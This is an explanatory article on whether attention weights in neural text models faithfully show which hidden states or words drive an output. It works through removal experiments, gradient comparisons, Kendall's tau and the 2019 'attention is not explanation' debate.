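# Attention weights as indicators of which hidden states matter for a model's output

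## What are attention weights, and when are they faithful?

An attention mechanism in a neural network combines many vectors into one by taking their weighted average. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, and anyone with access to a trained model can read them. In models that process text, each weight belongs to a position in the input, so a reader can easily shade the words by weight and take the darkest ones as the reasons for the model's output. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether this interpretation is correct. The answer depends largely on what the weights rank and what it means for one ranked item to matter more than another, neither of which the shading shows.

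### From tokens to an output

The models at the centre of the argument take text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder turns the T tokens into T vectors called hidden states, h_1 to h_T, one for each position. In the 2010s the encoder was usually a recurrent network, which processes the tokens in order and carries a running summary from each position to the next. A bidirectional recurrent network processes the tokens in both directions and joins the two summaries at each position.

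A small scoring function then assigns each hidden state a score e_i, which can be any real number, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

a_i = exp(e_i) / (exp(e_1) + … + exp(e_T))

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The context vector c is the sum of the hidden states, each multiplied by its weight, and a decoder, often a single layer, maps c to the output ŷ. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) write these two steps as c = Σ a_i h_i and ŷ = Dec(c) in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. Ordinary training adjusts the encoder, scoring function and decoder together to make ŷ correct, and it doesn't reward the weights for being informative to a human reader.

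In this example, a classifier reads a film review containing the three tokens *moving*, *overlong* and *film*, and outputs the probability that the review is positive. The numbers are made up, and each hidden state has two components, where a real model's would have hundreds.

| Token | Hidden state | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | (2, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
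| overlong | (−3, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| film | (1, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

The exponentials add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. The context vector is 0.67 × (2, 0) + 0.09 × (−3, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 0) = (1.31, 0.09). Suppose the decoder subtracts the second component from the first to get 1.22 and passes this through the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The output is 0.77, so the review counts as positive. A heat map of the weights would show *moving* dark, *film* pale and *overlong* almost white.

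### How the weights came to serve as explanations

Attention began in machine translation. Earlier neural translators compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and the decoder produced the translation from that vector alone. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck. Their model computes new weights, and so a new context vector, for each word of the translation. Trained on English and French sentences of up to 50 words, it scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 17.82 for the same kind of model without attention. Unlike the older model, it did not get much worse as sentences grew longer.

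The same work contains the first heat maps of attention weights, grids with English words along one side and French words along the other. When the model translated *European Economic Area*, the weight for the French *zone* fell on *Area*, skipping the two words before it, and then moved back one word at a time for the rest of the French phrase. A bilingual reader would have matched the words in much the same way. Bahdanau and colleagues described a weight as reflecting the "importance" of its hidden state for the next word, and that description remained in use.

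Even in translation, some attention weight falls on words other than the one being translated. To translate *the* into French, a model has to choose among *le*, *la*, *les* and *l'* based on the noun that follows, and in the example of *the man*, some of the weight went to *man*. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) traced the gap between attention and word-by-word alignment to this kind of weight on context words.

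Researchers soon began using attention weights as explanations in other tasks. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) used them to mark the parts of an image behind each word of a caption, as a way to visualize what the model "sees". In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) used attention to pick out the passages of a clinical note that supported each diagnosis or treatment code, and had a physician assess the passages. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They cited many papers that relied on it and acknowledged that one of the two had written such a paper himself. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attributed the appeal of the weights to their form, an explicit map from token to token, which resembles the way people read. *Explainable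 Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still offers attention weights over the sentences of a legal case as explanations, and supports them by deleting the top sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.

Today's language models use attention in a more tangled way. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrent network and introduced the transformer, which consists mostly of attention layers and small feed-forward networks. At every position, an attention layer computes three vectors from the incoming hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The score that links position i to position j is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by the square root of the key's length d_k. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights multiply the values, so that the layer sums transformed versions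 of the hidden states. In matrix form:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Each such computation is called a head. The base model of 2017 ran 8 heads in parallel in each attention layer, and its encoder and decoder each had 6 layers. A residual connection also adds each attention layer's input to its output, so a position's vector is passed on whatever weight it receives. A sentence of 20 tokens has 20 attention weights in the film-review classifier, but 6 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 19,200 in the encoder of that transformer, where none of them links a word directly to the final output. Vaswani and colleagues nonetheless suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". Most of the dispute of 2019 and 2020 concerned the simpler design, which has a single set of weights just before the decoder. If attention weights are good explanations anywhere, one would expect them to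 be so in that design.

### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately represent the process by which the model reached its output. When attention weights are used to highlight passages in a patient's note, a physician who knows which phrases support a diagnosis of anaemia can judge whether the highlights are plausible. The physician's approval does not show that the highlights are faithful, because medical training does not help determine which phrases the network used.

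Jacovi and Goldberg go further and argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with correct answers, since an explanation of a model's mistake can still be faithful. Even a measurable benefit to users is little evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of a mistake, but the highlights would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

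Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do serious harm. "Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes how the model reached its prediction. If the explanation is convincing but false, it may be worse than none, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

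Jacovi and Goldberg also propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so for every method somebody will find an input on which it misleads. They think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, so they want to know how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. One counterexample therefore settles very little about attention weights, because we need to know how often, and by how much, their ranking of hidden states differs from the correct one.

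### Hidden states or words

An attention weight a_i multiplies a hidden state, but a heat map displays it over a single word. Bahdanau and colleagues described each of their hidden states as holding information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the words around its position. In a review containing *not good*, the encoder can store the negation in the hidden state at *good*. A large weight at that position then applies to both words, and the heat map doesn't show in what proportions.

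There are two claims to test. The weaker claim is that attention weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by their importance for the output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this claim by removing hidden states from trained classifiers, and called it the "lowest standard of interpretability" that attention might be expected to meet. The stronger claim is that the weights rank the input words by importance. Jain and Wallace tested this claim, which Serrano and Smith describe as "a higher bar".

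A model can pass the test of the weaker claim and fail the test of the stronger one, because the two tests remove different things. The first sets a_i to zero after the encoder has finished, which leaves in place whatever the encoder copied from word i into the neighbouring hidden states. The second deletes word i and runs the encoder again, which can change every hidden state and every weight.

Drawing conclusions about words from hidden states also requires assuming that the hidden state at position i still mainly represents word i. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) states that anyone interpreting a classifier through its attention weights has to ensure that each hidden state preserves a good deal of information from its own input word. Some encoders guarantee this, including one in Wen and colleagues' comparison that processes each token separately. With that encoder, deleting a word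 is equivalent to deleting its hidden state, so a claim about which hidden states matter is also a claim about which words matter. Bidirectional recurrent encoders and transformers do not guarantee that hidden states preserve this information.

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) argue against using attention to identify which words matter, because attention weights record only one point in the computation, while other methods follow it all the way from a word to the output. Although attention weights are available with every prediction, Bastings and Filippova point out that a gradient takes only one backward pass through the network and a line of code. Their argument doesn't rule out the weaker claim that attention weights show which hidden states matter, since someone who wants to know how the attention layer itself works is asking about hidden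 states.

### Three meanings of "matters"

Even after we decide to rank hidden states, a hidden state can matter to an output in at least three senses. The film-review classifier shows that these senses can produce different rankings.

In the first sense, a hidden state matters if removing it changes the output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) proposed a general method of erasing part of a model's internal representation and observing how its decisions change. Serrano and Smith apply this method at the attention layer and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, because otherwise the context vector would shrink towards zero, which never happened in training. In the example, the output with all three states is 0.77. Removing *moving* lowers it to 0.41 and flips the verdict, removing *overlong* raises it to 0.85, and removing *film* raises it only to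 0.78. Attention gives *film* nearly three times the weight of *overlong*, yet removing *overlong* changes the output about six times as much. Removing *film* has little effect because its hidden state pushes the decoder towards roughly the same output as the other two combined.

Bastings and Filippova point out that erasing input words is an imperfect test of their importance. The altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because an important word is missing. The same concern applies, perhaps less strongly, to removing a hidden state from the context vector.

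The second sense is sensitivity to small changes: nudge a hidden state slightly and measure how far the output moves. Calculus gives the answer here without any experiment. If the attention weights stay fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden state is

∂ŷ/∂h_i = a_i × ∂ŷ/∂c

The second factor is the same for every position, so ranking the hidden states by the size of this derivative gives exactly the attention ranking, whatever the decoder. In this sense the weaker claim is true by construction, so confirming it reveals very little about the model. The comparison becomes informative when the derivative is taken through the encoder, with respect to the words, as in the tests of Jain and Wallace, who also hold the weights fixed.

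Bastings and Filippova distinguish this sensitivity from saliency, the effect that an input actually had on the prediction. One common estimate of saliency multiplies the derivative by the vector itself, because a model may be very sensitive to changes at a position whose current content contributes nothing. This gives the hidden states of *moving*, *overlong* and *film* scores of 1.33, −0.36 and 0.24, up to a common factor. The score for *overlong* is negative because it lowered the output, but its absolute value is again larger than that of *film*.

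In the third sense, a hidden state matters if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the output. Wen and colleagues use this sense and measure the reduction as mutual information, in bits. If a classifier labels half of all reviews positive, a hidden state that always reveals the label carries one bit, and one that looks the same in positive and negative reviews carries none. Mutual information is a property of many inputs taken together, so this sense, unlike the first two, does not apply to a single review.

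Mutual information also doesn't measure how much the output depends on a hidden state, so a result about it neither confirms nor refutes a result about removal. An encoder might store the verdict in every hidden state. Each would then carry the full bit, yet removing any one of them could leave the output unchanged. Removing a hidden state that is identical in every review could shift every output, even though that state carries no information.

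### Comparing two rankings

Attention gives one ranking of the hidden states and each measure of importance gives another, so a test needs a number for how far two rankings agree. The usual choice, and the one Jain and Wallace made, is Kendall's τ. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and if there are no ties,

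τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The value is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, and unrelated rankings average 0.

Suppose attention ranks four hidden states A, B, C, D and a removal test ranks them A, C, B, D. Of the six pairs, AB, AC, AD, BD and CD keep their order, and only BC is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Abdi (2007), in *The Kendall Rank Correlation Coefficient*, interprets τ as the probability that the two rankings agree on a randomly chosen pair minus the probability that they disagree, here 5/6 − 1/6. In the film review, the attention and removal rankings disagree on one of three pairs, so τ is only 0.33.

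With only four items, a τ of 0.67 is weak evidence of agreement. Abdi counts the possible orders: 4 of the 24 reach 0.67 or more, so a random ranking does as well 17 per cent of the time. Longer texts reduce the role of chance but bring another difficulty, because plain τ counts every pair equally, whether it contains the two most important hidden states or the two least important. The film reviews that Jain and Wallace used average 179 tokens, and a review of that length has 15,931 pairs, of which only 178 include the most-attended hidden state. A reader of a heat map cares mostly about the few darkest words, but two rankings can agree completely about those and still have a low τ because they order the remaining words differently.

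## Does removing the most-attended hidden states change the output?

A removal test can start with the most-attended hidden states, so it avoids the weakness of plain τ, which counts every pair equally. Serrano and Smith ran such tests in 2019 on 24 trained text classifiers. If attention correctly ranks the hidden states by importance, removing the top state should usually change the output more than removing any other, and removing a few top states should often change the decision.

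### How the experiment worked

To remove a hidden state, Serrano and Smith set its attention weight to zero, rescaled the others so that the context vector would not shrink, and ran the final layer again. If c is the original context vector, removing state i in this way changes it by

c′ − c = a_i / (1 − a_i) × (c − h_i)

The fraction grows with the attention weight, from about 0.01 at a weight of 0.01 to 1 at a weight of 0.5. The bracketed term is small when the removed state resembles the average of all the states, as the state for *film* did in the film-review classifier.

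Serrano and Smith intervened at the attention layer because deleting a word would also have changed the encoder's output, making it impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the attention layer. *Enjoy the Salience* (2021) later adapted the test to the stronger claim that attention weights indicate which words matter, by deleting the words themselves in steps of 5 per cent of the text.

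The classifiers worked on four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average words | Average sentences | Test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | topic of a question | 10 | 104 | 6.2 | 50,000 |
| IMDB | rating in a film review | 10 | 395 | 16.2 | 13,548 |
| Amazon | rating in a product review | 5 | 73 | 4.3 | 650,000 |
| Yelp | rating in a business review | 5 | 125 | 7.0 | 50,000 |

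For each dataset, Serrano and Smith trained six models. Three had two attention layers, one to combine the words of each sentence into a vector and one to combine the sentence vectors. The other three had a single attention layer over all the words. Each group of three included one model with a bidirectional recurrent encoder, one with a convolutional encoder (which lets a position draw only on its two nearest neighbours on either side), and one with no encoder. All six models used additive attention, in which a small network with one tanh layer computes the scores, and ended in a single linear layer followed by a softmax over the classes. The tests changed only the last attention layer, so in the two-layer models each removed hidden state represented a whole sentence.

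### Removing one hidden state

For each text, Serrano and Smith removed the most-attended state, restored it, and removed another state chosen at random. They measured how much each removal changed the output distribution using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. In the vast majority of texts, removing the most-attended state changed the output more. In the exceptions, the difference in effect was mostly tiny, and the two states mostly had nearly equal attention weights, although the two-layer models on Yahoo Answers had more exceptions with a wide gap between the weights.

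This comparison is lenient. A random word in a 395-word review has an average weight of about 0.0025, so by the formula above, removing it can hardly move the context vector. Removing the top state would have less effect only if that state were very close to the average. The size of the advantage is more informative, and by that measure attention weights did worse. Even when the top weight exceeded the random one by 0.4, the two removals often had nearly the same effect. Removing the top state had a clearly larger effect only when the gap was wider and that state held most of the attention.

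Serrano and Smith also counted decision flips, cases in which a removal changed the class with the highest probability. These are their results for the two-layer recurrent models, in per cent of test texts:

| Dataset | Only removing the top state flips the decision | Only removing the random state does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
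| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the removals flipped the decision, it was the removal of the top state 3 to 9 times as often as the other. But removing the top state left 86 to 91 per cent of decisions unchanged. Serrano and Smith found this surprising because these models usually attend to ten sentences or fewer, so the top sentence is a substantial part of the text. Across all 24 models, removing the top state flipped between 4.5 per cent of decisions (a convolutional model on Yahoo Answers) and 41.4 per cent (a model without an encoder on IMDB).

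If the classifier was confident, its output can change a lot while its decision stays the same. An unchanged decision therefore doesn't show that the top state was irrelevant. It also doesn't show whether removing another state, or a group of states, would have changed the decision.

### Removing states until the decision flips

If attention weights explain a decision well, the states with the highest weights should be a short list of those the decision depended on. To test this, Serrano and Smith removed states from the highest weight down until the decision flipped. Ideally they would have compared the number removed with the size of the smallest set whose removal flips the decision. But a text with only 20 hidden states has more than a million possible sets, so they compared attention with three other rankings instead.

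One ranking was random. Another used the gradient, here the derivative of the predicted class's probability ŷ with respect to each attention weight. If the other weights stay fixed, this derivative equals h_i · ∂ŷ/∂c. It is positive for a state that supports the decision and negative for one that opposes it, and it doesn't depend directly on how much attention the state received. The last ranking multiplied this gradient by the attention weight, which gives the same saliency estimate as in the film-review example.

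Removing states in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than removing them at random, and gradient order worked better still. For 10 of the 16 models with encoders, gradient order flipped the decision with fewer removals than attention order in more than half of the test texts. For all 16, the texts where gradient order took fewer removals outnumbered those where attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention usually did slightly better than ranking by gradient alone.

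These rankings differ near the top as well as among the tiny weights. In most models, flipping the decision typically required removing about 0.25 less of the total attention weight when states were removed in gradient or product order than in attention order. When Serrano and Smith repeated the single-state test, removing the top state of the product ranking flipped more decisions than removing the most-attended state in all 24 models. The gap was widest in the one-layer convolutional model on Amazon, where the two removals flipped 35.4 and 8.1 per cent of decisions respectively. The most-attended state was therefore often not the best one to remove. In the two-layer recurrent models, however, the gap was much smaller, and removing the top state of the product ranking still left more than 80 per cent of decisions unchanged.

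Part of the gradient's advantage comes from its sign. Attention weights are never negative, so they don't distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it. A heavily attended sentence may be evidence against the decision, in which case removing it strengthens the decision. Ranking by gradient removes such sentences last. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that their test uses a strict definition of importance, tied to the winning class, and that attention could instead be expected to pick out the states that push hardest towards any class. They did not test this looser definition, and their results are weaker evidence against attention under it.

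Serrano and Smith were also struck by how late the decisions flipped. For several combinations of model, dataset and ranking, the model's decision on the median text didn't change until all or nearly all of the hidden states had been removed. In one-layer recurrent models, which typically attend to hundreds of words, the decision often didn't flip until many states with tiny weights had been removed. A list of several hundred words would be of little use as an explanation, even if it were perfectly ordered. The figures exclude texts for which the decision stayed the same even after they removed the last state by replacing the context vector with zeros.

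### The reach of the encoder

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrent encoders copy the evidence from a few informative words into many hidden states, so that the decision changes only after most of those states are removed. The results for the one-layer models fit this explanation. With a convolutional encoder, which can spread evidence only to near neighbours, decisions flipped after far fewer removals than with a recurrent one. Without an encoder, the share of states that had to be removed fell sharply again. On Amazon, even with the least efficient ranking, more than half of the words had to be removed in only 12.4 per cent of reviews. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the two-layer models, probably because a text has so few sentences that a sentence's near neighbours make up much of it.

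Attention also did better when the encoder drew on less of the surrounding text. In models without an encoder, attention order was generally as efficient as gradient order or more efficient. On IMDB, removing the most-attended word from the one-layer model without an encoder flipped 27.9 per cent of decisions, while removing the word with the highest gradient flipped 11.4 per cent. Removing the top word in the product ranking flipped 36.8 per cent, so attention still left out something useful about the content of each state.

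Decisions flipped faster in the models without an encoder, but random removal also became more effective, so the faster flips alone are not evidence for attention. Serrano and Smith attribute them to more brittle decisions, because without an encoder each word's vector has to encode the evidence for a class by itself, regardless of the surrounding words. The evidence for attention is that it compares better with the gradient in these models. These results don't show how much an encoder mixes information between positions, which requires measuring the hidden states directly.

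### When two states carry the same evidence

A model's decision may stay the same after a hidden state is removed, either because that state was unimportant or because another state carries the same evidence. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which several sentences each reveal the topic, so removing any one of them does not change the decision.

The decoder from the film-review example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a review has three hidden states, again with invented numbers:

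| Token | Hidden state | Attention weight | Output after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| delightful | (3, 0) | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| charming | (3, 0) | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| slow | (−1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.95 |

With all three states, the output is 0.93. Removing either *delightful* or *charming* lowers it by about 0.02, and removing *slow* raises it by about 0.02. Judged by single removals, all three states matter little and almost equally. But removing *delightful* and *charming* together lowers the output to 0.27 and reverses the verdict. The model used both words, so attention, which gives them 90 per cent of the weight, describes the computation better than single removals do.

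Rescaling contributes to this result. Removing a state and rescaling the other weights gives the same context vector as keeping the state's weight and replacing its content with the weighted average of the other states. If one of those states duplicates the removed one, the replacement restores most of the missing evidence.

Philosophers of causation call this problem overdetermination. In David Lewis's influential account, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that interpretability research assumes this kind of account, and so systematically misses causes when several of them would each have been enough. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for an idealised model. Changing any one of several components to its value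 on another input can flip a decision, even though removing any one of them does not. In the proof's example, each removal shifts the decision score by half a unit, but flipping the decision takes a full unit.

Removing hidden states in groups can reveal duplicates. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this at the level of words by planting invented tokens in the Portuguese training data of a model that classifies what a user wants. Either of two tokens was enough to decide the class. Interaction measures, which compare the effect of removing words together with the effects of removing them separately, suited this redundant evidence. The planted tokens gave no reliable check for evidence carried by one word alone, or by two words only in combination, because the model had not encoded those rules as planted.

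Duplicate evidence may explain many of the decisions that survived a single removal in Serrano and Smith's experiments. It explains their results on sets of states less well, because if attention had ranked all the duplicates at the top, removing states in that order would have flipped the decision early. Flipping the decision often took more removals in attention order than in gradient order, so in those texts the states ranked highest by attention included some that the decision did not need. Serrano and Smith computed each ranking only once, before the first removal. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, recompute the ranking after every step, since a word can become important once its duplicate is removed.

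### Does removal produce unfamiliar inputs?

The other objection to erasure is that it produces unfamiliar inputs, which Bastings and Filippova also said of deleting words. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, this problem gets worse as they remove more states. After one removal, the context vector is still an average of most of the text's hidden states. After several hundred, it may consist of a few states to which the model had given almost no weight. Little in training would have taught the final layer to respond sensibly to those states on their own, so output flips that occur only after many removals are harder to interpret than those that occur after a few.

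Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) examined the objection for input words in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They accept that removing a word causes any resulting change in a trained model's output. But they argue that the size of the change may depend on accidents such as the network's random initialisation, because the model was never trained to handle incomplete inputs. People who read an importance score expect it to reflect what the model learned from data.

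Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy fell least when a mask token replaced the words or when the attention layers ignored them, which is the closest equivalent to setting attention weights to zero. Replacing word vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using the mask token. They then trained models on incomplete texts as well as full ones. This improved accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on full texts by only 0.7 points on average.

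Training on incomplete texts also changed how important words appeared to be. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions, removing the words that a random search had picked as most important lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in ordinary models, but only 31.6 points in models trained on incomplete texts. Much of the drop in ordinary models may therefore come from their unfamiliarity with incomplete texts, though the retrained models may also have learned to rely on different words. Madsen and colleagues similarly hide a random share of the words in half of the training examples, and they also test statistically whether the incomplete texts still resemble what the model saw in training.

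Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects of removing one of a model's internal parts. Deletion is the loss of the information that the part carried, and spoofing is the damage done when the replacement value misleads the rest of the model. To limit spoofing, they replace each part with the constant that harms the model's performance least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a task of completing a sentence with the right name. For the median component, the damage was only 11.1 per cent of the damage from replacing it with zeros, so most of the apparent importance under replacement with zeros was spoofing. Serrano and Smith's rescaling produces zeros only when no states are left. Because it otherwise fills the gap with an average of the same text's other states, it is more likely to understate a state's importance than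 to exaggerate it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common kinds of intervention push hidden states away from their natural distribution. They call this shift harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways, which are parts of the network that play no role on ordinary inputs. In the pernicious case, an intervention may produce the expected output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, and so lead researchers to a wrong conclusion.

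Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, so they knew which interventions depended on the pathways. Two standard measures of how far the altered state lay from natural ones were of little use in detecting the wrong mechanism, and did worse than chance on a pronoun task. Forcing the later units back into their normal range and checking whether the decision stayed the same worked better, but this method often failed when each unit was within its range and only the combination was unusual.

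Serrano and Smith's classifiers largely avoid this problem because only a linear layer and a softmax follow their last attention layer, so there are no later hidden units for an unusual context vector to activate. In a transformer, many layers may follow the one being tested. Liu and Chen found almost no sign of such pathways in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of intervention on a grammar task, when the search for an effective change had to avoid the directions the model normally uses.

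## What did the dispute over "attention is not explanation" establish?

Serrano and Smith tested whether attention ranks hidden states correctly, whereas the better-known dispute of 2019 was mostly about terminology. Jain and Wallace started it by setting two requirements for attention weights to count as a faithful explanation of a model's output: the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce a different output. They reported that models with recurrent encoders did not consistently meet either requirement. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on the first requirement but rejected most of what Jain and Wallace had concluded from the second.

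### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace trained models for text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a bidirectional recurrent network. They compared it with an averaging encoder, which computes each hidden state from one word alone. Additive and dot-product attention gave broadly similar results, and the figures here are for additive attention.

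Their gradient measure estimates how strongly the output responds to the word at position t. If x_t is the vector that represents this word, the measure is

g_t = |x_t · ∂ŷ/∂x_t|

This is the absolute value of the saliency estimate from the film-review example, computed for words instead of hidden states. Jain and Wallace treated the attention weights as constants when they computed it, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a word at the weights shown in the heat map.

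For their leave-one-out measure, they deleted the word, reran the whole model and took the total variation distance between the two outputs, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities. With two classes, this equals the change in either probability. Both measures ignore whether a word supports or opposes the output, so attention's lack of sign doesn't put it at a disadvantage here, as it did against the signed gradients in Serrano and Smith's tests.

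The table gives mean values of Kendall's τ, with one number per class where Jain and Wallace separated the classes:

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.05, 0.14 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 | 0.30, 0.31 |
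| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.34, 0.33 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.77, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.32 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 | 0.42, 0.44 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 2 (questions needing two facts) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

"Attention is not Explanation" reported a mean τ between attention and gradients of 0.08 to 0.47 with the BiLSTM and 0.48 to 0.84 with the averaging encoder, across all datasets and classes. A τ of 0.40 means that the two rankings order 70 per cent of word pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. Almost every correlation on IMDB was statistically significant, but this is little evidence of close agreement, because even a weak correlation is significant in a long text.

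*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace, 2019) repeated the comparison on hospital notes with average lengths above 2,500 tokens. Mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 with a BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 with an encoder that handles each word separately.

Much of the contrast between the encoders follows from the algebra. A change to word t can reach the output through every hidden state, so with fixed attention weights

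∂ŷ/∂x_t = Σ_i a_i (∂h_i/∂x_t)ᵀ ∂ŷ/∂c

With the averaging encoder, word t affects only h_t, so the gradient for that word has a single nonzero term, and a_t is a factor in it. Attention is therefore almost certain to correlate somewhat with the gradient it is supposed to match. The same is true of leave-one-out scores, because deleting a word removes only its own hidden state, and the effect also grows with a_t.

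With a BiLSTM, the sum mixes the weights of every position whose hidden state depends on word t. The drop in τ therefore suggests that words influence the output through hidden states at other positions, as Jain and Wallace suspected. It is not evidence that attention misranks the hidden states themselves, because the two rankings of hidden states agree by construction.

### How unimportant words distort τ

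Jain and Wallace acknowledged that irrelevant words may add noise to τ and lower it artificially. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) shows how large this effect can be with the sentence *The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great*. Two invented importance measures both give *great* by far the highest score. The other six words score between 0.01 and 0.06, so heat maps of the two measures would look nearly the same. But the measures rank those six words in opposite orders. Of the 21 pairs of words, the 6 that include *great* keep their order and the other 15 are reversed, so τ = (6 − 15)/21 = −0.43.

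The effect also appears in real data. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows a sentence from SST for which several measures highlight roughly the same words, although the average τ between them is 0.01.

Jukić and colleagues recommend Pearson's r, which compares the scores themselves and is 0.99 in their example. But one dominant word can push r close to 1 regardless of the other words' scores. Switching from τ to r may not change the conclusions about attention either, since Neely and colleagues got similar results with both in 2022.

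Another remedy is to compare only the top k words, but then the result depends on k. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that choosing k separately for each sentence, based on the pattern of its scores, reduced the disagreement between measures. Jain and Wallace had left open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures only on the top few words.

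They gave two reasons for thinking that noise alone did not explain the low τ. First, τ was much higher with the averaging encoder, although irrelevant words should add noise there too. This reason is weaker than it looks, because with that encoder the attention weight is a factor in every word's gradient, so it helps order the unimportant words too. The second reason is stronger. In the BiLSTM models, gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, except in natural language inference. If the order of the minor words were pure noise, it should have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much.

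### Are gradients a fair standard?

Agreement with gradients supports attention weights only if gradients rank the words correctly. Jain and Wallace said they did not regard their measures as the truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that such a test still assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal.

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) checked this assumption by comparing five newer importance measures with one another. LIME fits a simple model to the outputs for many partly masked copies of the text. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and DeepLIFT compares the network's activations on those two inputs. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The paper applied all five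 measures to a BiLSTM like Jain and Wallace's and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. For the transformer, it used attention rollout, which combines the weights of all layers into one score per token.

| Model | Mean τ among the other measures | Mean τ between attention and those measures |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| DistilBERT | 0.11 | 0.17 |

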